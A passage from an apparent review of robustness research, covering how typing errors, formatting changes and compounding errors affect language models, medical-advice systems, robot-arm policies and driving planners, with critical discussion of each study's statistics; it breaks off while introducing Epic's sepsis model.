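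Misspellings add tokens to a text, and the extra length alone might confuse a model. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 GSM8K problems, comparing typing errors with filler and with neutral padding adjusted to add as many tokens as the errors did.

| Version of the problems | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
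| Keyboard noise | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues take the accuracy gap between padding and keyboard noise as evidence that fragments, rather than length, reduce accuracy. But that gap of 2 points, or ten problems out of 500, could easily be chance. Swaps created as many fragments as keyboard noise, yet accuracy was higher with swaps than with padding. They acknowledge that swaps don't fit the pattern. The filler results are better evidence against length as the main cause, because filler added the most tokens and did little harm in any experiment.

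Their other evidence comes from 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer to the damaged question, and almost tripled them after adjustment for the number of added tokens. But the cases covered damage rates from 5% to 30%, and heavier damage produces more fragments and also makes more words unreadable, so this analysis can't fully separate the two effects.

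A restoration experiment looked inside the models. Zhu and colleagues ran each problem in its clean form and recorded two things: the attention scores, and the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. They then ran the version with swapped letters and substituted the clean attention scores, the clean embeddings or both. If $A$ is accuracy, the share of the loss that a substitution recovers is

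$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{restored}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}$$

A negative value means that the substitution made matters worse.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from swaps | 34 points | 24 points | 22 points |
| Clean attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Clean embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% |

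Restoring the correct attention without the correct embeddings hurt performance, presumably because it directed the model to a word that was still garbled. Restoring both recovered about half of the loss or more. In a separate test, reducing the attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points, so the models seem to need these fragments to work out the intended word.

Each percentage in the table is based on 100 problems, and the uncertainty is large. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval is 24% to 88% for clean embeddings alone and 41% to 103% for both together, so the embeddings may cause most of the damage in that model. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, had an initial loss of only 14 points, which made its percentages too unstable to interpret.

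### Which words the errors hit

A damaged word matters most when nothing else in the text supplies the same information. Zhu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems to which earlier researchers had added irrelevant sentences. Damaging the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while the same amount of damage to an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

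Among problems that a model had solved in their clean form, swaps led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't. A story about a farmer's apples still makes sense if "apples" is misspelled, but the number of apples usually appears only once, so the rest of the text can't be used to correct it.

Part of this loss comes from edits that change the correct answer. If a swap turns "14 apples" into "41 apples", the benchmark's answer key still has the answer to the original problem, so the scoring program marks a model wrong even if it solves the altered problem correctly. No language model could recover the original number from the text alone, and a spellchecker can't either, because 41 is a valid number. In a safety-critical system, such an error is at least as dangerous as a misspelling that the model can't decipher, since neither the model nor a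 person reading the input has any sign that something is wrong.

### Why other studies found smaller losses

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found much smaller losses in French. They removed apostrophes, removed accents or inserted keyboard errors in questions from seven tasks, and tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. At the higher of two intensities, accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points, averaged over the three kinds of edit. Missing apostrophes and accents did little harm, but keyboard errors alone lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points, compared with 11.2 to 14.6 points for the four small models in Zhu and colleagues' study.

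Neither the error rate nor the choice of models explains the gap between the two studies well. Both studies put one wrong keystroke in roughly 10% of words. Larger models in the French study lost less accuracy, but several of its models were about as large as those in the English study and came from the same families. The tasks also overlap, since both studies include a version of HellaSwag.

The difference probably comes more from which words the errors hit and how the researchers scored the answers. Yu and colleagues protected numbers, answer options and other words essential to the task. They excluded some changes that would have produced a different French word, and had two language models check every altered question and human reviewers check a sample. They also read the answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, so the model couldn't fail by replying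 in an unexpected form. Their results are a better estimate of the effect of careless spelling when the important facts are intact, but provide little evidence about errors such as a wrong digit in a dose.

The effect of input errors depends on the task and the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters. Many people type Japanese as Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so a small typing mistake can garble a whole word. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces nonsense. Wrong keys lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 54.2%. Letters in the wrong order lowered accuracy by 10.9 points on commonsense questions but only 2.5 points on questions about academic subjects.

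Replacing a word with one that sounds like it lowered the score by only 0.4 points, even when this turned "currently" into "original sin". This makes it harder to interpret a result from Zhu and colleagues, who found that altered characters lowered a model's accuracy on Chinese arithmetic from 94% to 64%. They replaced characters with neighbours in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. But Chinese typists usually enter sounds and choose from a list, so their mistakes are more likely to be words that sound alike.

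Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 older open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models had to match each of 500 voice assistant commands, about seven words long on average, with one of 60 purposes, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean commands, typing errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25.9 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean commands but lost 11.7 points, so comparing only clean scores would not have shown that typing errors affected it much more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

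| Study | Text | Loss from typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, four small models | English questions, numbers not protected | 11.2 to 14.6 points |
| Yu and colleagues | French questions, numbers protected | 0.9 to 4.0 points |
| Mibayashi and Ohshima | Japanese questions, answer options intact | 2.1 to 10.1 points |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Commands of about seven words | 1.3 to 25.9 points |

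The length of the text probably explains some of this variation. The damaged word in a seven-word command may be the only one that shows its purpose, while a long passage often repeats its main points. The extreme figures are also uncertain. Ganesh and colleagues inserted the errors only once, and a different random set could have changed the models' ranking. In the Japanese study, the least accurate model lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it scored only 35% on clean four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

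The amount of noise, the task and the model don't fully explain how much a score falls. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K in several experiments, each with keyboard noise in 10% of words. The score fell by 18.0 points in the main experiment, 5.2 in the comparison with padding and 38 in a test that repaired individual tokens. Sampling error is too small to explain a range that wide, so something else in the set-up must matter, such as the instructions to the model or the way the software inserts errors. A single figure for a model's loss "at 10% typing errors" is therefore a poor guide to its loss in another application.

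### Layout and scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhu and colleagues, showed that minor changes to a prompt's template can also affect a model's performance. For example, a template might put "Question:" on its own line or separate the answer options with commas instead of line breaks. The words stay the same and are spelled correctly, so damaged tokens can't explain the effect.

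One objection to findings of this kind is that the scoring may be more sensitive than the model. Suppose a test takes the most probable option as the model's answer, and a new layout lowers the correct option's probability from 51% to 49% and raises its rival's from 49% to 51%. The probabilities have hardly changed, but the score on that question drops from 1 to 0. Yu and colleagues found that when French questions were misspelled, most of the answers that changed from right to wrong were on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities with the correct spelling.

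Rules about the form of an answer can have even larger effects. Ganesh and colleagues limited each reply to 20 tokens, and a small DeepSeek model scored zero because it used all 20 on reasoning before reaching an answer. The larger DeepSeek model that lost 25.9 points to typing errors might also have run out of tokens on some questions, if the errors made its reasoning longer. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 42% of clean GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 90% when it could write out its reasoning. When answering directly, it solved more of the problems with keyboard noise (50%) than of the clean ones.

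Such failures may be only artefacts when a person reads the output, because they can understand "the second option" as an answer even if the test expected "B". But when a program that accepts only "B" controls a pump or an alarm, a reply in the wrong form is a real failure.

Some changes of format also change the task. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answered an astronomy question with "cold atomic interstellar medium". After Kodavali and Singh reordered the options and replaced a wrong one with "All of the above", the model chose the new option. The reordering should make no difference, but the new option makes the question trickier and could mislead a person too.

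### Scanned, incomplete and misaligned records

Scanning software often confuses characters that look alike, such as the letter O and zero. Zhu and colleagues simulated such errors in arithmetic problems given to Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. It solved 95% of 100 problems without errors, 91% when 10% of words had scanning errors and 93% when 20% did. It solved only 79% when 10% of words had swapped letters, even though scanning errors broke the text into more fragments. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fragments from scanning errors follow familiar patterns, while those from swapped letters are unusual.

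The number of fragments alone doesn't predict the harm, which is an important limit on the tokenisation account. Testing that explanation properly would require a direct measure of how familiar the fragments are. With only 100 problems, the results also can't rule out a loss of several points from scanning errors. A scan may also lose a line or merge two columns, and single-character errors don't represent those failures.

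A malformed record can do harm even when every token in it is ordinary. Suppose a table of blood results lists sodium at 140, potassium at 4.1 and glucose at 5.5, all in millimoles per litre and all normal. If the first value goes missing and the others shift one column to the left, the record shows sodium at 4.1 and potassium at 5.5. A simple range check would catch the sodium value, which is impossible in a living patient, but the potassium value is plausible, though high. A model that receives only the potassium column cannot detect the error, even if it handles misspellings well.

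A wrong unit, such as the nurse's 154 pounds entered in a form that uses kilograms, is just as hard to spot. To detect the mistake, a model would need another fact about the patient that conflicts with the entry, such as a recent weight or a height.

Missing information is easier to study because researchers can delete it. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, removed either the symptoms or the test results from written medical cases and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for a diagnosis. Either deletion clearly lowered its accuracy. On the easier of two sets of cases, losing the symptoms did more harm than losing the test results. Some loss is unavoidable, since a doctor would also do worse without those facts. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the model points out that something is missing or gives a confident diagnosis anyway, which matters more for safety.

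### Changes to patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether the style of a patient's message changes a model's medical advice in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They used 61 cases of cancer patients with questions about their care and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each in nine ways, including extra spaces, typing errors, capital letters and more colourful or uncertain language. They tested GPT-4 from 2023, two Llama-3 models from 2024 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

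From each reply, the researchers extracted whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so they also asked the unaltered questions repeatedly and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

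| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases for which Gourabathina and colleagues had reliable advice from clinicians, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. Despite these errors, overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed because the models' other advice became more accurate. With extra spaces inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

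The results for spaces and lower case are the most troubling, because those changes remove no medical information. The results for tone are harder to judge. For uncertain language, Gourabathina and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to rewrite the messages with phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe". "I maybe have chest pain" is weaker evidence of a heart problem than "I have chest pain", so different advice could be reasonable. Llama-3-8B also classified the models' replies, although the researchers checked its classifications by hand.

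They then tried seven of the changes on 1,333 written cases with known diagnoses, both as complete descriptions and in simulated conversations. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 5.2 to 9.1 points, whichever change they made. Such uniform losses are surprising, because different kinds of damage had very different effects in other experiments, and it isn't obvious why capital letters should do as much harm as typing errors. The models may be sensitive to any change to the original text, but a processing step shared by all the altered cases could also produce this pattern.

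When Ganesh and colleagues converted commands to lower case, the loss was exactly zero for all 28 models. This suggests that the commands were already in lower case and that the test changed nothing, so the finding doesn't contradict these results.

### Models compared with medical students

A change in a model's advice is easier to interpret if people have responded to the same messages. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected answers from people and models on 800 versions of medical cases. The models were again GPT-4, the two Llama-3 models and a version of Palmyra-Med. The people were 36 medical students, whom the study calls clinicians. For every version, three students answered each of the three questions, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

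Changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students, while changes of format affected the students more. For the format changes, GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarised the patient's answers. Students who read these versions recommended fewer tests and more care at home than those who read the originals, and they agreed with each other less about the summaries.

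The students' reaction may have been sensible, because a conversation or summary can leave out or play down a symptom, which gives the reader less reason to order a test. If that happened here, the error lies in the summary, and a human decision-maker passes it on. This matters in practice because many clinics already use language models to summarise notes. A model that gives the same advice before and after the summary isn't necessarily more reliable, since it may recommend tests for nearly everyone.

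The models in MedPerturb did almost exactly that. They hardly ever recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or other resource. This creates a problem for the comparison of sensitivity to style, which uses mutual information. Mutual information measures how much the answer $b$ to the original case reveals about the answer $a$ to the altered one:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

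High mutual information is supposed to indicate stable decisions, but a decision-maker who almost always gives the same answer can't score highly. A model that recommends care at home in 2% of cases and never changes its answer has a mutual information of only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes the answer in 10% of all cases, half in each direction, is less stable but scores about 0.51 bits.

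The students' higher mutual information is therefore weak evidence that they were less sensitive to style. The design also has a bias in the opposite direction, because different students read the original and altered versions, and ordinary disagreement between them would have made their decisions look less stable than they were. The share of answers that changed, corrected for differences between individual readers, would be easier to interpret than mutual information.

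### Content, format and tone

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of changes to the same medical questions, again using GPT-4.1-mini. Changes to content and format had larger effects than changes to tone. The researchers changed the format by adding a list of possible answers, or by asking whether an answer other than the model's original one was correct. They changed the tone by adding a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, or by switching from the third person to the first. Because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the change in accuracy understates how many answers changed.

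The largest part of the study used real questions that patients had written to an online medical service. Several more advanced models received these questions both as written and after a language model had rewritten them as neutral medical descriptions. The rewriting was meant to keep the clinical facts and remove the patient's style. With the neutral versions, the models proposed fewer diagnoses, and a larger share of those were plausible. But their lists also left out more of the likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones.

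Suppose a model proposes six diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, and four are plausible, including a blood clot in the lung. After the input is rewritten, the model proposes four diagnoses, and three are plausible, but the clot is missing. The share of plausible diagnoses has risen from 67% to 75%, and the list looks more like a doctor's, since Li and colleagues found that doctors' lists were much shorter than the models'. But a doctor who leaves the clot off a written list may have considered it and ruled it out, while a patient who relies on the model's list would never hear of it.

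## Experiments on how errors carry into later steps

Most of the experiments so far give a model one input and score one output. In a closed loop, such as driving, one wrong action can lead to a situation absent from the training data, where the next error is more likely.

### How the cost of imitation grows

Developers often train robots and cars by imitation. An expert performs the task, and the model learns to choose the action the expert took in each recorded situation. The learned rule, called a policy, chooses an action in every situation. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total penalty for a policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

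Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step a car spends off the road. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the learned policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

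Until its first mistake, the learned policy meets the same situations as the expert. If $\varepsilon_t$ is its error probability at step $t$ in those situations, the chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on its training data may be no guide, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one. The extra cost is therefore at most

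$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the limit is equivalent to 10 wasted steps out of 100. The total reaches this limit if all the errors fall on the first step, where the policy then has a 10% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. If the errors are spread evenly, the total is about 5. If each mistake wasted only the step on which it occurred, the total would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

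Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case where errors do grow over later steps. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own last answer. If its error rate in training is 0.1%, their formula gives an average of about 4.7 wrong answers in a sequence of 100.

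### Training on the situations the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy to imitate an expert, then lets the policy act and records the situations it reaches. The expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The developer adds these new examples to the old ones, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

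The matching bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The bound follows from replacing the policy with the expert on the last step, then on the last two, and so on. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the error probability at that step, so the $T$ changes add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

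With $u = 1$, the limit on the example's extra cost falls from 10 to 0.1, but this requires an expert who could undo the effects of any mistake almost at once. If the first mistake sends a car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit returns to 10.

DAgger's guarantee also depends on an expert who can label thousands of unfamiliar situations and a type of policy flexible enough to fit all those labels. The guarantee includes an additional term that doesn't grow with $T$. Comparing 10 with 0.1 assumes the same error rate in both cases, but the learner encounters more varied situations than the expert, and these may be harder.

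In one experiment, a simple controller steered a kart in a video game, on a track it could fall off. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly identical and gave few examples of recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart stopped falling. The gain was much smaller for reading handwritten words, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its guess at one letter to help read the next, but that guess was only a small part of each input, so a mistake had little effect on the next letter.

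Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that growth need not be quadratic. With a fixed number of expert demonstrations, the total error of ordinary imitation can grow in proportion to $T$ if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so $\varepsilon$ can fall as $T$ rises. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one rule covers every step, and that the policies under consideration include the expert's own.

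The problem is worse for continuous actions such as steering angles, which a learned policy almost never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially with $T$, even in a system where small disturbances fade on their own. Ordinary imitation avoids this if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations.

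### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one of seven conditions before each task. The table shows the success rates of four of these models, in percent.

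| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Same, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
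| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The results for starting pose fit the theory of imitation, since a new pose immediately puts the arm in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. The wrist camera helped partly because Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that views the whole scene, so a model with a wrist camera still had one familiar view.

The models' tolerance of reworded instructions is misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks when the instruction was blank. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), an arm reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers removed it, and it made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". Models with success rates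 above 90% on the original tasks scored zero on some of the altered versions.

Models tested in 2026 do better, but camera changes remain a common weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tests overall and 96.2% of those with a new starting pose, but only 60.9% of those with a changed camera. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO but 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, and did worst with new starting poses and cameras. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that ranked fourth of 14 overall but succeeded in only 9.8% of tests with a changed camera.

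*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 models on robot-arm tasks, with 22 changes made before the arm moves and 20 made during the task, such as moving the target while the arm is reaching for it. The changes made during the task lowered the success rate by 26.5 percentage points on average, and those made beforehand lowered it by about 32 points. The two sets contain different changes, so these averages don't show whether the timing matters.

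The model LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the researchers moved an object's destination before the task, but only 29.2% when they moved it during the task. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when made beforehand and 60.8% when made during the task. A late camera change affects only the remaining movements, whereas moving the destination can make movements already under way wrong. Testing a model only with changes made before a task therefore doesn't show how well it handles changes made during one.

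Combining changes produced the worst failures. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6% of the time under one change and 94.2% under another. If the two caused failures independently, its success rate under both would have been about 66%, but it was 12.5%. Four other models scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same pair. The test has eight tasks, so all five results are close to one task in eight. The combination may have made the other seven nearly impossible for any model, in which case the low scores reflect the test's design more than how errors interact.

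### From a detection error to a driving plan

Driving software often works in stages. A detector finds vehicles in each image, a tracker links the detections over time to estimate speed, a predictor extends the motion into the future, and a planner chooses a path. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested existing detectors on a different car with different cameras.

One detector was trained on images taken half a second apart, but was then used on a different car that supplied ten images a second. The detector estimates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between images. A 4-centimetre position error therefore causes a speed error of 0.08 metres per second over half a second, but 0.4 metres per second over a tenth of a second. At the faster rate, the detector estimated a median speed of 0.41 metres per second for parked vehicles. Updating its memory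 every half second, as in training, removed this false motion.

If a predictor extended that speed over four seconds, it would place the parked car 1.6 metres from its true position. A planner that had left one metre of clearance might brake or swerve. If the false motion pointed away from the road, the same error might have no effect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, states that an error reaches the plan only if it changes something the planner uses, such as an object's position or predicted path.

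Ordinary detection scores treat all errors alike, although some would require hard braking and others no response at all (*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues therefore connected three detectors to two planners and simulated 16 seconds of driving, before and after correcting each detector for the new cameras. Mean average precision, or mAP, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well a detector finds vehicles. The last two columns show the percentage of simulated drives in which the car was at fault for a collision.

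| Detector | mAP | Collisions, PDM-Closed | Collisions, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-embedding | 0.029 → 0.450 | 25.8 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 25.8 |
| Anchor-sampling | 0.346 → 0.446 | 17.0 → 15.2 | 31.0 → 27.3 |
| Driving-stack release | 0.204 → 0.405 | 19.9 → 12.7 | 26.9 → 27.2 |
| True object positions | – | 6.9 | 29.5 |

Better detection reduced collisions in five of the six combinations. But the detector that led to the fewest collisions with PDM-Closed had the lowest mAP of the three corrected versions. Diffusion Planner collided often even when it received the true positions, so better detection could do little to prevent the collisions caused by the planner itself.

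*MoDitector* (2025) separates detection errors from planning errors by checking a plan against the objects the detector reported instead of the true ones. A collision counts as a detection failure if the plan avoids every reported object but hits an unreported pedestrian, and as a planning failure if the plan hits a reported object.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

An open-loop test scores a planner on images recorded while a human drove. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) explains that errors can't accumulate in this test, because the next image comes from the human's drive even if the planner chooses to speed up. A closed-loop test carries out the plan in a simulator, so the planner's next input reflects its own actions.

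Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on a planner that they had trained further in several ways. The speed offset in the table is the planned speed in the first part of the plan minus the car's current speed, in metres per second.

| Further training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Speed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.18 |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
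| Imitation, then reward for the whole planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.70 |
| Imitation, then reward for repeated execution | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | −0.07 |

The version with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. The car follows only the first 0.53 seconds of each plan before making a new one, so it repeats the small speed-up each time. If the offset stayed at 0.70 metres per second, seven plans would add 4.9 metres per second, about 18 kilometres per hour, in under four seconds. This problem barely affects the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 on average when the researchers made the start of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster.

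In the last row, the planner received the car's new speed and position during training, but the images stayed as recorded. As in DAgger, it learned from states its own actions had produced, but from a reward instead of an expert's labels.

Zhu and colleagues also found a shortcut that works only in open loop. A car's current acceleration shows whether the human driver has started to brake, so a planner can learn to continue braking without using the scene ahead. This fails in closed loop, where no human starts the braking, so the team hid or blurred the acceleration during training.

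The evidence on success rates is limited because the closed-loop test has only 90 four-second events, half of them scenes where the original planner failed in open loop. The fall from 82.2% to 78.1% is about four events, though the rise in collisions, from four events to about eleven, is harder to dismiss. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements and can't react to the car. On NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, the same reward for the whole planned path raised both the open-loop score and closed-loop success, from 88.3% to 89.6%. A better open-loop score can therefore accompany either safer or more dangerous driving.

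### Errors inside a chain of reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning also uses its earlier outputs as inputs. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginnings of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish the solutions. They altered the beginnings in five ways, using 100 problems for each type of alteration. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, with the original and altered text, as well as the accuracy of the smallest model and a much larger one.

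| Alteration | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4 → 78.4 | 80 → 22 | 99 → 92 |
| Different unit | 94.8 → 86.2 | 83 → 50 | 99 → 91 |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 96.4 → 93.5 | 86 → 79 | 98 → 98 |
| Missing steps | 95.2 → 93.0 | 78 → 63 | 98 → 98 |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8 → 97.4 | 99 → 93 | 99 → 99 |

In one problem, the altered text gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out that $89 should have been $33, recalculated it and reached the right answer. Both models still had the original question, so they had enough information to detect the error.

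The false claims also gave the model a wrong equation but left the correct one in place. They lowered average accuracy by about 3 points, while replacing the correct result lowered it by 18. An error seems to do much less harm when the correct value is still present.

The answers with changed units still gave the correct quantity. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes, which equals the correct answer of 160 minutes. A person could convert the answer, but a program that expected minutes would read it as 9,600 minutes, 60 times too long. Some of the questions didn't specify a unit, so the scoring may have rejected reasonable answers.

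The result for irrelevant additions is weak evidence of robustness, because in the published examples the altered text already contains the final answer. Larger models generally recovered better from wrong calculations, but companies don't disclose the sizes of several of them, so the estimated effect of size rests partly on guesses. The tests also used short solutions with errors researchers had inserted, and a model may be worse at noticing a mistake that follows from its own misreading of the question.

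### When later steps correct an error

Whether an error fades or grows depends on how much of it survives each step. Suppose a car is $e_t$ centimetres from its intended path, each step leaves a fraction $a$ of that distance, and a new error of $\delta$ is added:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta$$

With $\delta$ of 1 centimetre and $a = 0.9$, the distance levels off at 10 centimetres. After 100 steps, it reaches 1 metre with $a = 1$ and 26 metres with $a = 1.05$. The new error per step is the same in each case, so testing single predictions could not distinguish them.

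To make $a$ small, a system needs fresh information about its situation and a policy that responds to it correctly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested the value of fresh information by freezing the camera image at the moment of a disturbance. After the researchers moved the target object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. In undisturbed runs, live images raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points. When the object was moved, the live images showed its new position, but the model rarely used them successfully.

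Using new images more often isn't enough either. On five difficult disturbances, five models averaged 21.6% success when they completed each planned series of movements before using a new image, 24.1% when they replanned from a new image halfway through, and 19.2% when they replanned after an eighth of the series. More frequent planning gives a policy more chances to correct an error but also more chances to repeat a bias, as the speeding planner did.

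The same study tested three simple responses to a disturbance. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five models but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Pausing may have helped because some disturbances, such as a briefly blocked view, pass by themselves. Returning the arm to its earlier pose made little difference for most models. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five, by 17 to 41 points, presumably because the disturbance had changed the scene those movements were suited to.

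## Follow-up studies of medical systems in use

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can check a model's predictions against real outcomes. In external validation, they run a model, without retraining it, on data from patients from another hospital or time period and compare its outputs with the recorded diagnoses.

Most of these studies report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half:

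$$\text{AUC} = \mathbb{P}(s_{\text{ill}} > s_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(s_{\text{ill}} = s_{\text{healthy}})$$

The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common the illness is, so a hospital also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model from data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis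 Prediction Model*.

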